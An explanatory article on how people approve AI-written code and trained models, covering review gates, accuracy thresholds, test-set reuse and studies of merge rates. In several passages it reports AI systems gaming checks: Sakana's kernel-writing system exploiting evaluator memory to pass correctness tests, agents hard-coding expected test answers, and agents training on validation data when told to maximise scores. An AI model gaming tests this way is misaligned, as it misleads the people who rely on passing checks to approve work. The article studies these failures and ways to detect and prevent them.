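# Human Sign-Off on AI-Generated Code and Models

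## Generated systems and the points at which a person approves them

Sign-off is a named person's recorded decision to let a piece of software go into use. A generated system is software or a machine-learning model built mostly by an AI system, so the person who signs it off is mostly judging an AI's work rather than a colleague's. Sign-off usually happens at a gate, a point in the production process that work cannot pass until it meets a condition, such as a minimum test score, or a person approves it.

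Software teams required approval for code changes long before AI could program, but the amount of work awaiting approval has grown. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and exchange code, counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with a draft by an AI agent, or about 3.7 million a day. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a codebase, shown line by line for review before anyone merges it, and an agent is a program built on a language model that can edit files and run commands by itself. These agent-drafted requests made up more than 40% of all pull requests on the site, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), an index that can detect only public pull requests with a visible trace of an agent, reports a lower share of 30.1%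 across 32 programming languages in October. Google (2026) said that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and described that code as "approved by engineers". None of these figures measures quality, and Google's phrase does not specify what the engineers did before they approved the code.

### A code change, from request to release

Suppose an online shop wants customers to be able to correct a delivery address after they have paid. A developer describes the feature in a few sentences and gives the task to an agent. The agent reads the shop's repository, which stores its code and every earlier version, then edits the files involved and often writes tests. It works on a branch, a separate copy where edits leave the main code untouched. GitHub's agent, Copilot, works this way. According to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, it can reach only the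 repository it is working in and does not merge its own changes. The developer decides whether to open a pull request, ask for another attempt or discard the work.

Automated tests come next. These programs run the code on chosen inputs and check whether the outputs are as expected. One test might place an order, change the address and check that the database holds the new address. On most teams, a server runs the tests after every edit, and the pull request shows a green tick or a red cross.

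GitHub's default settings also require a person to approve this step. The automated scripts that run the tests can have access to passwords and other secrets, so after its agent pushes a change, GitHub doesn't run them until someone has inspected the change and clicked "Approve and run workflows". This delays the test results. In March 2026, GitHub began letting administrators turn the requirement off (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). GitHub warns in the setting's documentation that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository.

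The pull request shows the reviewer a description of the change (often written by the agent), a list of the files changed, the test results, and the diff, which shows the lines removed and added. Many pull requests also include comments from an AI reviewer, a model that reads a proposed change and comments on it or blocks it. The human reviewer can approve the request, ask for changes or close it. Where a repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the developer who asked Copilot for the work, so someone else has to approve it.

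The reviewer who approves a pull request does not always have to be human. Since September 2026, a repository can count Copilot's review towards the required number of approvals, as GitHub explained in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default, and Copilot's approval lapses if new edits follow.

Once the approvals are in, someone merges the change into the main code and the team releases it to customers. Many teams have automated the release so that it starts within minutes of the merge. For these teams, approving the pull request is the last decision a person makes before the release.

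Much agent-written code reaches the main branch without a recorded review by a second person. Amplifying sampled 268 merged agent pull requests from July and August 2026, excluding small personal projects, and found that someone other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. (This contradicts the claim in its summary that "most merged agent work still passes a human".) Nearly all the pull requests from GitHub's agent had been reviewed, but most of those from Codex and Devin had not. The sample is small and covers only public code, and developers may read an agent's work without recording a review, but a merge is still weak evidence that a second person looked at the change.

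### A trained model, from data to release

Now suppose the same shop wants to flag orders that look fraudulent. It has records of past orders, each labeled as fraud or not. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Before training starts, the team sets aside some of the records as a held-out test set, used only to measure the model, because a model can do well on the examples it was trained on and still fail on new ones. An agent can do most of this work, including cleaning the data, writing the training program, trying dozens of settings and proposing the best run.

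After training, the team runs the model on the held-out records and compares its answers with the labels. The result may be a single figure, such as 96% of orders classified correctly. The team will normally have set a threshold that a system must reach before anyone puts it forward for approval. How much a pass proves depends on statistics that the single figure does not show.

A model that reaches the threshold goes into a model registry, which stores each version with its scores, its status and a record of the data and code used to build it. The approver reads the entry and changes the status from candidate to approved. Release software then deploys the model, perhaps on a small share of orders at first.

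The two pipelines overlap, because the training program and the program that computes the score are both code. Each should have gone through its own pull request. If an agent wrote them and nobody read them, the person approving the model is relying on a score produced by unread code.

### Three things a person may have to approve

"Approving the AI's work" can mean approving a single action, a code change or a finished model, and the approver has different evidence in each case.

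An agent may stop during a task to ask permission for one action, such as running a command, deleting a folder or sending a message. The prompt typically shows the command, sometimes with a line about its purpose, and lets the person allow or refuse it. Most of the context needed to understand the action is missing. If the command starts a script, the prompt may show the script's name but not its contents. The approver also does not see what the agent will do next with the result, and a series of steps that each look harmless can add up to something nobody would have agreed to. Pressing GitHub's "Approve and run workflows" button is the same kind of approval, since it permits some scripts to run and is not a judgment of the code's quality.

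The approver has far more information with a code change, because they can read every altered line. The problem lies in the code that did not change. In the shop's case, the diff might show a correct, well-tested way of updating the address in the database. It would not show that a program the agent never touched prints the warehouse's labels as soon as a customer pays, so parcels would still go to the old address.

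The reasons for the change are usually missing as well. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026), an essay by a software engineer who uses these tools daily, points out that review developed as a check on the reasoning of an author who had weighed the alternatives and could answer questions about them. An agent also works through alternatives, but the record of that usually disappears once the diff exists, and the reviewer has to reconstruct it. Osmani cites a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". He proposes a decision log in which the agent records what it was trying to do and what it ruled out. The log would save the reviewer time, but it is also generated text and needs checking against the code. It also can't settle whether the shop should have wanted the feature, which Osmani thinks is for people to judge.

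A reviewer cannot read a finished model as they would read code. The model is a file of numbers, up to many billions of them, and a reviewer would learn nothing useful from comparing two versions line by line. The approver sees the score on the held-out set and perhaps separate scores for different groups of customers, some sample outputs and a written summary. The approver does not see how the model arrives at its answers, most of the training data, or how the model behaves on kinds of orders that are missing from the test set.

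Approval at one point does not imply approval at another. A developer who allows two hundred reasonable commands in an afternoon has not thereby judged the resulting program. Someone who approves a change to a training program has not judged the model it will produce, because the model also depends on the data and exists only after the program has run. An organisation that claims human approval of its AI-generated software should therefore be able to say which of these things the person approved.

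### Why the decision comes late

In both pipelines, a person reviews the work near the end, partly because the evidence an approver wants does not exist earlier. Tests need code to run on, and a score needs a trained model. Reviewers' time is also scarce, so it makes sense for automated checks to reject what they can first. Agents have shortened the early stages too. When a person took a week to build a feature, colleagues had that week to hear about it and object, but an agent may finish before anyone else knows the work has begun.

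By then, refusal has become difficult. A model has no faulty line that someone could simply correct, so refusing it often means training again, which takes time and computing power and may not produce a better result. The team may also have promised a release date. Agents have made it somewhat easier to refuse code because they can produce another draft with little effort. Still, approving takes one click, while a reviewer who refuses has to find the fault, explain it and read the next version.

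The reviewer's explanation may also go unanswered. Osmani reports on *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort* (2026), an analysis of 33,707 pull requests by agents. About 28% merged almost at once, but agents tended to stop responding when a reviewer's feedback was subjective. The reviewer can then fix the code by hand, abandon it or approve it as it is.

Some developers approve a plan before any code exists, when rejecting it means discarding only a few paragraphs. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone and ships around 40 pull requests a day. Chen writes detailed plans, lets 20 to 30 agents work from them for hours, and has largely stopped reading the code, which goes through an automated check before it merges. Because Chen wrote the plans, nobody has to reconstruct the intent behind each change. However, a person can't tell from a plan what the finished code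 does, and Osmani doubts that the method would work on a large team with an old codebase and many users.

### The person in the loop

A process has a *human in the loop* when it cannot continue without a person's decision. With a *human on the loop*, the process runs by itself while a person samples the results and can intervene. Osmani expects code review to move towards the second arrangement because there is already too much code to read every line. Neither term specifies how thorough the review must be, so a reviewer who presses "approve" after two seconds still counts as in the loop.

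One reason to doubt the two-second approval is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. People act on a machine's mistaken advice, and they miss problems because the machine raised no alarm. Both errors can happen when someone reviews a pull request. A reviewer can easily take the green tick from the tests as a sign that nothing is wrong. Every Copilot review now also includes what GitHub calls an "approval assessment", which indicates whether the change is ready to approve, and a reviewer can read it before forming their own view.

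The difficulty is older than AI-written code. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at pilots and the operators of chemical plants and other automated processes. Designers who considered operators unreliable automated whatever they could and left the operators to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to this work. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log did not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills also fade without practice, so operators become less able to step in during an emergency. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later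 operators could not be expected to have. She concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task", because if the designers had installed the computer for making better decisions than the operator, the operator had no sound basis for judging those decisions.

Some parts of Bainbridge's argument apply to code review better than others. The half-hour limit on attention applies only loosely, because the code stays the same while the reviewer reads it, and the reviewer can take an hour or come back the next day. The point about skill fits better, because most of today's reviewers learned to judge code by writing it, and agents now do much of the writing. The point about the impossible task applies wherever an agent writes code that its approver could not have written. Bainbridge held that if operators had to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must work by methods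 and at a pace they could follow, even where that was not the most technically efficient way. In code review, that would mean making small changes in a style the reviewer knows, which would give up some of the speed that made the agent worth using.

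## Setting an accuracy threshold and knowing what a pass proves

The approver of a trained model relies largely on its score, so the team's choice of threshold matters a lot. For a code change, the approver relies on automated tests instead, which also have gaps. In most tools, setting the threshold takes only a line or two of configuration.

### From a score to an approval

A typical pipeline in Amazon SageMaker, Amazon's cloud service for building and running models, trains a model, evaluates it and compares its score with a threshold in a condition step. The pipeline in SageMaker's *Quick Start* registers the model if its error is below 5 and otherwise fails the run. The team can give a newly registered version the status "PendingManualApproval", which it keeps until someone changes it to "Approved" or "Rejected". AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* explains that, in Amazon's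 ready-made project templates, approving a version starts its deployment, even if someone had rejected it earlier. Rejecting a live version brings back the latest version that is still approved.

An "Approved" status in a register doesn't prove that a person reviewed the model, because a team can write code that sets the status from the evaluation result. The example in Amazon SageMaker's *SageMaker Pipelines California Housing* registers and deploys a model that beats the threshold, and emails the data science team only when one falls short.

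Valohai, a company with a similar product, documents one rule that stops the pipeline if accuracy is below 0.90 and another that pauses it until a person approves. Valohai's *Pipeline Conditions and Actions* says the reviewer sees the outputs and logs, the metrics that triggered the request, and buttons to approve or reject. The training script prints the score in a set format. Valohai warns that if the format is wrong, the condition never triggers. The pipeline would then continue even if accuracy was below 0.90. It is safer to reverse the rule, so that a model moves forward only when a valid score is present. If an agent wrote the script, the approver should also check that someone has read it.

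### When the reviewer does not answer

DataRobot, which also sells software for deploying models, lets administrators choose what happens to a request that nobody reviews. DataRobot's *Deployment approval policies* gives the example of cancelling a model replacement after seven days without a review, and reminders can go out as often as every 12 hours. The technical reference, DataRobot's *Approval workflows*, lists two automatic actions, "cancel" and "approve". With no action set, the request stays open. With "approve", a new model can go live without anyone reviewing it. Deleting a policy also applies its automatic action to every deployment still waiting, so deleting a policy set to "approve" approves them all, though the software shows a warning first.

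A pending approval request does not always prevent a model from being used. According to DataRobot's *Model deployment approval workflow*, a new deployment flagged "NEEDS APPROVAL" can still make predictions, although the company recommends speaking to an administrator before using it.

Harness, which makes release software, also allows approval on time-out. Its *Schedule automatic approvals* explains how to give an approval step a time limit and treat running out of time as success. nullplatform's *Approval request lifecycle* describes a stricter process, in which an unanswered request is marked "expired" and the log lists automatic approvals separately from manual ones. Any team that uses time-outs needs at least to record the two kinds of approval separately, because a time-out involves no named person and so is not a sign-off.

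### A fixed number or a margin over the current model

TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, supports the two usual kinds of threshold. A value threshold is a fixed number, such as 95% accuracy. A change threshold is a required difference between the candidate's score and that of a baseline model, normally the last one that passed. The difference can be absolute (one percentage point) or relative (one percent of the baseline's score).

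A fixed accuracy threshold can express what the business needs, but it becomes outdated. If fraudsters change their methods and orders become harder to classify, the current model may no longer reach 95%, and the gate will reject a candidate that is better than the current model. Requiring a margin over the current model's score avoids this problem. It also removes some luck from the comparison, because both models are tested on the same records and a batch with many hard cases lowers both scores.

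A margin used alone has two weaknesses. The first run has no baseline, and TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* notes that the software then ignores the change threshold, so a first model could pass with any score. Small losses can also add up if a team allows them, perhaps because the new model is cheaper to run. If each release may be up to half a point worse than the last, ten releases can lose five points without any of them failing the check. A fixed minimum score alongside the margin addresses both weaknesses.

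### How often a weak model passes

Suppose the online shop requires 95% accuracy on 1,000 held-out orders, and a candidate's true accuracy is 94%. True accuracy here means the share it would get right over an unlimited supply of similar orders. The candidate should fail, but its score varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(0.94 × 0.06 / 1,000), or about 0.75 percentage points. The threshold is 1.3 standard deviations above the true accuracy, and under the binomial distribution the candidate has a 10% chance of getting 950 or more orders right and passing.

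| True accuracy | Chance of scoring at least 95% on 1,000 examples | Chance on 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0.6% | under 0.001% |
| 94% | 10% | under 0.001% |
| 95% | 54% | 51% |
| 96% | 95% | over 99.99% |

A 10% risk might be tolerable for one candidate, but the risk grows when an agent produces dozens. If an agent tries 20 models that are all truly 94% accurate, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The best of the 20 will typically score around 95.4%, and the register entry will show that score with no record of the other 19. With 10,000 test examples, the chance that any of the 20 passes is below one in 5,000.

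Candidates trained on the same data tend to fail on the same hard orders, so their scores are not independent. If all 20 made exactly the same errors, the chance of a lucky pass would still be 10%, and real cases lie somewhere between that and the figure for independent candidates. An approver who knows how many candidates the agent tried can at least work out the worst-case chance. The simplest remedy is to run only the winner on a second held-out set. A 94% model that passed the first set by luck again has a 10% chance of passing the second.

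A team can also set the passing score above the accuracy it needs. A score of 950 out of 1,000 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 93.5% to 96.3% (exact 95% confidence interval). To be 95% confident that the true accuracy is at least 95%, the team would need at least 962 correct answers, but a model with a true accuracy of 96% would miss that score more than half the time. With 10,000 examples, a score of about 95.4% is enough, and a 96% model would almost always reach it.

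### What one accuracy figure hides

In a test set of 10,000 orders with 100 frauds, a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate. The model now in use catches 70 of the frauds and wrongly flags 100 honest customers, which makes 130 errors and an accuracy of 98.7%. A new candidate catches 80 and wrongly flags 200, for an accuracy of 97.8%. The more accurate a model is in this example, the less fraud it catches, and a threshold of 99% would pass only the model that never flags anything.

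The obvious fix is to report the share of frauds caught separately from the number of honest orders flagged. But the first figure rests on a small sample. A test set of 1,000 orders contains only about ten frauds, and a model that catches eight of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. Teams often have to collect extra examples of the rare class for this reason. Google's tutorial, TensorFlow (2021), warns that checking only top-level metrics such as accuracy before release "might not be enough".

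Some behaviour may not appear in the test. Suppose the model refused no legitimate wheelchair orders in 1,000 tests. If such refusals happen in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n tests without a refusal, we can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/n. For a shop with 100,000 orders a month, that allows up to 300 refusals a month. The rule assumes that the test orders are a random sample of the orders the model will handle, so it gives no guarantee if the records came from last winter and the model goes live in summer.

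### Why reusing a test set inflates the score

A held-out set gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy only while nobody uses its results to build the model. Once a team adjusts the model in response to a score, information about those records leaks into the next version. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that an attacker can climb a leaderboard this way without any learning. The attacker submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept set matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. In the paper's simulation, 4,000 of the 12,000 answers determined the public score. The attacker's final entry beat chance on those 4,000 but not on the other 8,000.

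The inflation from this attack grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the size of the test set. The proposed remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Small lucky gains stay hidden, so nobody can build on them, and the worst-case error grows only with the logarithm of k. On 1,785 submissions to a competition on the contest site Kaggle, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary method, because little overfitting had occurred. The leading entries also failed on roughly the same examples, the overlap between candidates described above.

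Recent results on the harm from ordinary test-set reuse are fairly reassuring. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and chose their settings (learning rate, training length and so on) using either a separate validation set or the test set itself. Tuning on the test set raised average scores by about 0.1 points on a common image benchmark and by up to 2.8 points on small language tasks. Rankings hardly changed when every model was tuned this way, but when only one model in a comparison was, 18 of 40 models overtook a model they should not have beaten. A candidate's margin over the current model could be inflated in the same way if an agent tuned the candidate on the test set and nobody did so for the current model. The study used random search, which ignores earlier results when it picks the next setting. Fregonara and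 colleagues expect that methods that learn from earlier attempts, as an agent does, could inflate scores more.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents built on Claude, Anthropic's model, work on eight tasks for up to several hundred rounds. After each round, the agents saw only their score on a validation set they could not open. Those scores stayed close to their scores on a hidden set throughout. The agents did just as well when the score was replaced with a single bit showing whether they had beaten their previous best. The researchers then gave agents the validation records and told them to maximise the score at all costs, in some tasks with smaller or noisier data to make cheating more rewarding. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden one, often because the agent had trained on the validation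 examples.

So it matters whether the agent could read the test records. In the first experiment the software blocked access to them, which is a stronger safeguard than telling the agent not to look. Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect the cheating afterwards. They had a model summarise each winning strategy in at most 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had only the training data. The fresh agent could mostly reproduce genuine improvements, but not gains from memorised records. The check caught all 38 inflated checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

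A model bought from outside, or built on one that was, may have been trained on the test questions. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that small models trained on public test questions can achieve strong leaderboard scores without meaningful generalisation. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that the Ladder's protection also weakens when a model must do well on several measures at once. Few submissions set a record on a single measure, but many more are the best on some weighting of ten measures, and each of those reveals something about the hidden data. In deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks, this richer feedback produced a false winner in 95% of trials on average, compared with 49% when the attacker saw only new records on a single combined score. The paper leaves open how often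 the problem arises in normal development. The fraud example supports reporting several measures, but a team that does so needs a larger test set, or a fresh one more often.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even an honest score on a large, fresh test set can be a poor guide to how a model will perform on other data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets their starting weights and the order of the data. Their accuracy on the standard test was nearly identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a model's standard score was little help in predicting its accuracy.

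D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The data can't show which of these models is right, so the choice among them is arbitrary. They found this in medical systems. Ten models for detecting eye disease gave similar results on photographs from familiar cameras but different results on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data. Among models for skin conditions, they found that accuracy within some skin types varied more than overall accuracy did, though they treat this result as exploratory and the samples were small.

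Even when the camera stays the same, a patient's diagnosis can depend on which of several similarly performing models is used. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 medical-imaging models in groups of 50 that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, all but two models were statistically indistinguishable from the best in their group. Yet the diagnosis depended on the choice of model for 1.2% of images in the most stable group and 50% in the least stable. An approver who signs off one of these models therefore also accepts its arbitrary answers for the images on which the models disagree.

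Lockfisch and colleagues suggest running several models together and sending the cases where they disagree to an expert. This misses cases that every model gets wrong in the same way, some of which appeared in their data. The main remedy in D'Amour's paper is the stress test, which checks behaviour that the ordinary test does not measure. The shop could compare error rates by country, test on orders from a sale week, or change only the customer's name and check that the fraud score stays the same. Choosing the right tests takes knowledge of the business, although *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) addresses part of the problem by defining the smallest stress test needed to decide between two candidates.

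### Choosing the threshold from the cost of errors

It is better to base a threshold on what each kind of error costs than on a round number like 95%, which usually has no argument behind it. Suppose a missed fraud costs the shop $100 and a false alarm costs $5 in staff time and annoyance. On the 10,000 test orders, flagging nothing costs $10,000. The current model, with 30 misses and 100 false alarms, costs $3,500. The candidate, with 20 misses and 200 false alarms, costs $3,000, so it is the better model even though it has the lowest accuracy of the three options.

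Nobody knows exactly what a missed fraud or a false alarm costs, but a rough comparison is often enough. The candidate catches ten more frauds and raises 100 more false alarms, so it is worth having if a missed fraud costs more than ten times as much as a false alarm. People may readily agree on whether it does, even if they would never agree on a dollar figure.

The same costs determine when the model should flag an order. Fraud models usually give a probability of fraud, and an order is worth flagging when the expected loss from a miss exceeds the expected loss from a false alarm. Here that means flagging orders with a probability above 5 / (5 + 100), or about 4.8%, provided the model's probabilities are accurate. A 50% cut-off makes sense only if the two errors cost the same.

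Before acting on a $500 difference, the team should check that it is more than luck by looking at the frauds that only one of the two models caught. If the candidate alone caught 12 and the old model alone caught 2, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 1% of the time. If the numbers were 25 and 15, the net gain would still be ten frauds, but a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

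The gate can pass a bad model or refuse a good one, and how strict it should be depends on which error would do more harm. If the shop can release the model to 1% of orders and withdraw it within the hour, a wrong approval does little harm and a bare pass may be enough. If a lender will use the model for the next year to decide who gets credit, it makes sense to demand the 962 out of 1,000, or to pay for 10,000 labelled examples and avoid most of the trade-off. Human reviewers make both kinds of error too, but estimating how often requires a different method.

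For rare and very expensive errors, the rule of three gives the required test size. A team that can tolerate a particular failure once in 100,000 orders would need about 300,000 test orders with no such failure. Few teams can label that many, so most have to limit the damage another way, such as by capping the value of orders the model may approve without human review.

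## What passing tests leaves unproved about generated code

A code change usually has to pass every automated test. The tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose, so this threshold is not necessarily stricter than 95% accuracy, even though it allows no failures. Code can pass and still be wrong because the tests miss a case, because an agent fitted the code to the tests, or because the same agent wrote both and made the same mistake in each.

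### A case the tests miss

Suppose a function splits an order's delivery charge evenly over the items in the parcel. The tests try two items and five items, and both pass. Then a customer buys only a gift voucher, which is sent by email. The parcel has no items, so the function divides by zero and crashes. A coverage report would still have shown 100%, because the tests had run every line of the function.

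Programmers can't close such gaps by testing every input. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer checking a billion of them a second would need almost 600 years. The rule of three doesn't help either, because it assumes a random sample. Programmers usually pick test inputs by hand, so a thousand passing tests may all follow the same easy path through the code.

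### Code fitted to its tests

If a test checks that the tax on a $100 order comes to $8.25, an agent that can't get the calculation right could add a line that returns 8.25 whenever the order is $100. The test would then pass, but the tax on other orders would still be wrong. A reviewer would probably notice that line, but could more easily miss code that hides an error by returning a plausible default, or a small edit that makes the test accept a wider range of answers.

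A public example is the AI CUDA Engineer, a system the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. It used language models to write and repeatedly improve kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana reported kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A kernel's speed counted only if its answer matched PyTorch's.

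Soon after Sakana published the kernels, outsiders began reading and rerunning them. One kernel had a reported speed-up of about 150 times, but once someone corrected it, it was roughly three times slower than PyTorch. The test program had computed the right answer with PyTorch before running the kernel. When the kernel requested memory for its output, it apparently received the block that still contained PyTorch's answer, so it could skip most of the work and still match. When one user ran the two programs in the opposite order, the kernel failed the check.

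In a correction to its announcement, Sakana confirmed that the system had exploited memory in the evaluation code and so avoided the correctness check in a number of cases. The system had also found other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, tightened the test program and said it would revise its paper. The system generated many variants and kept the fastest ones that passed. A search like that tends to find a hole in the checker if there is one, even without any intention to deceive. The size of the speed-up was itself a reason for suspicion, since engineers had already spent years making PyTorch fast.

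Some benchmark operators now look for this kind of cheating. According to its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, Artificial Analysis scores an attempt as zero, even if it would otherwise pass, when a scanner and an AI judge find that the agent reached prohibited solution material. An ordinary pull request usually gets no such check, and in most repositories the tests sit next to the code, where the agent can read them. A team can make special-casing harder by hiding some tests from the agent, just as Bertran and colleagues kept the validation records away from their agents.

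### When the agent writes the tests as well

A shop asks an AI agent to write code that gives free delivery on orders over $50. The agent reads this as "$50 or more" and writes both the code and a test that way, so the test checks that delivery is free for an order of exactly $50. The test passes because it contains the same misreading as the code. More tests by the same agent would probably not help, because they would start from that misreading too.

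An agent can also write a test that checks nothing useful, for instance by running the new code and recording its output as the expected answer. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple partial check used in FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The benchmark runs an agent's new tests on the old, unfixed code and requires them to fail, because a test that passes both before and after a fix is no evidence that the fix works.

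This check would not catch the delivery mistake. The old code charged everyone for delivery, so the mistaken test fails on the old code, as the check requires, and passes on the new code. To catch a misreading of the request, somebody has to work out a few expected results from it before looking at the code or the agent's tests. For example, they could take a minute to ask the shop what a customer with a $50 order should pay.

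### What maintainers made of code that passed

Most of the evidence on how often passing code falls short in practice comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, an AI agent receives a real problem report and the project's code from before the fix. It writes a patch, or set of code changes, without seeing the tests. The patch passes if the tests for the problem now succeed and the tests for existing features still do.

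In March 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of whether the maintainers of such projects, the developers who decide what goes into them, would accept the patches. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Two of them work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's tasks and came from five models, of which the oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them who had written each patch.

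Maintainers disagree with each other, and with their own past decisions, so some rejections are weak evidence of a bad patch. To estimate how many, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR treated that as the highest rate anyone could expect and divided every model's merge rate by it. For example, if a model passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks and the maintainers accept 25 of its patches, the adjusted merge rate is 25 / 0.68, or about 37%. The test score stays at 60% because every human patch passed the tests. The adjustment shrinks the gap between the test score and the merge rate from 35 points to 23.

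After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, and maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the passing patches. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

With so few human patches, the true value of the 68% rate for human patches could plausibly be from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some patches already in their projects, which would have raised the human rate and made the AI patches look worse by comparison. But METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as acceptable if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, and the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

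Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for a rejection:

- The patch did not solve the reported problem, or had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code in the project.
- The code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

Tests are supposed to catch the first two, so those rejections are direct evidence of missing cases. Tests do not normally measure the third. The mix of rejection reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches from it that passed the tests and did not work. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would once have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

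METR cautions that each agent had one attempt and no chance to revise, while a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. It thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers could not run live tests or style checks because the code was an old version, and they relied on METR's statement that the patches had passed. They were also told to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

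The largest limit of this evidence is now its age. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025, and maintainers may not reject half of the passing patches from a current model. METR also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. Joel Becker, a co-author, commented that even two- to tenfold gaps close quickly when capabilities double every three to six months, as reported in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. On that view, maintainers would soon accept half of agents' work on 50-minute tasks, but test scores would also have risen by then and could still overstate what maintainers would accept. METR found weak signs that the maintainers' merge rate was rising more slowly than the test score,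 but the result depended on which models METR included.

### Correct code that fails, and answers from memory

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description, often bad enough that correct code would fail. In one task, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem report never mentioned. In another, the tests covered three bugs, only one of which was in the description.

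OpenAI's finding seems to conflict with METR's study, in which maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The samples explain much of the difference. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where one would expect to find broken tests, and the flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the full benchmark. METR's sample was small, came from three projects and was not random. A failed test is still a good reason to inspect the code, but it doesn't prove that the code is wrong.

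OpenAI's other objection was that models had seen some of the answers. SWE-bench tasks come from public code, which AI developers use for training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of certain fixes, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced the parameter, and included a prediction that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. So hiding the tests does not fully prevent an agent from fitting code to them if it learned the project's history in training.

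OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The research group Epoch AI labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, where it estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were also broken.

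One category in that second audit, tests that check too little to catch an incomplete fix, bears directly on sign-off. Human engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, while a review led by AI agents did so in 4.1%. Both reviewed only tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so neither figure includes any weak tests the filter missed. A team that asks an agent whether its tests are thorough enough may get too favourable an answer.

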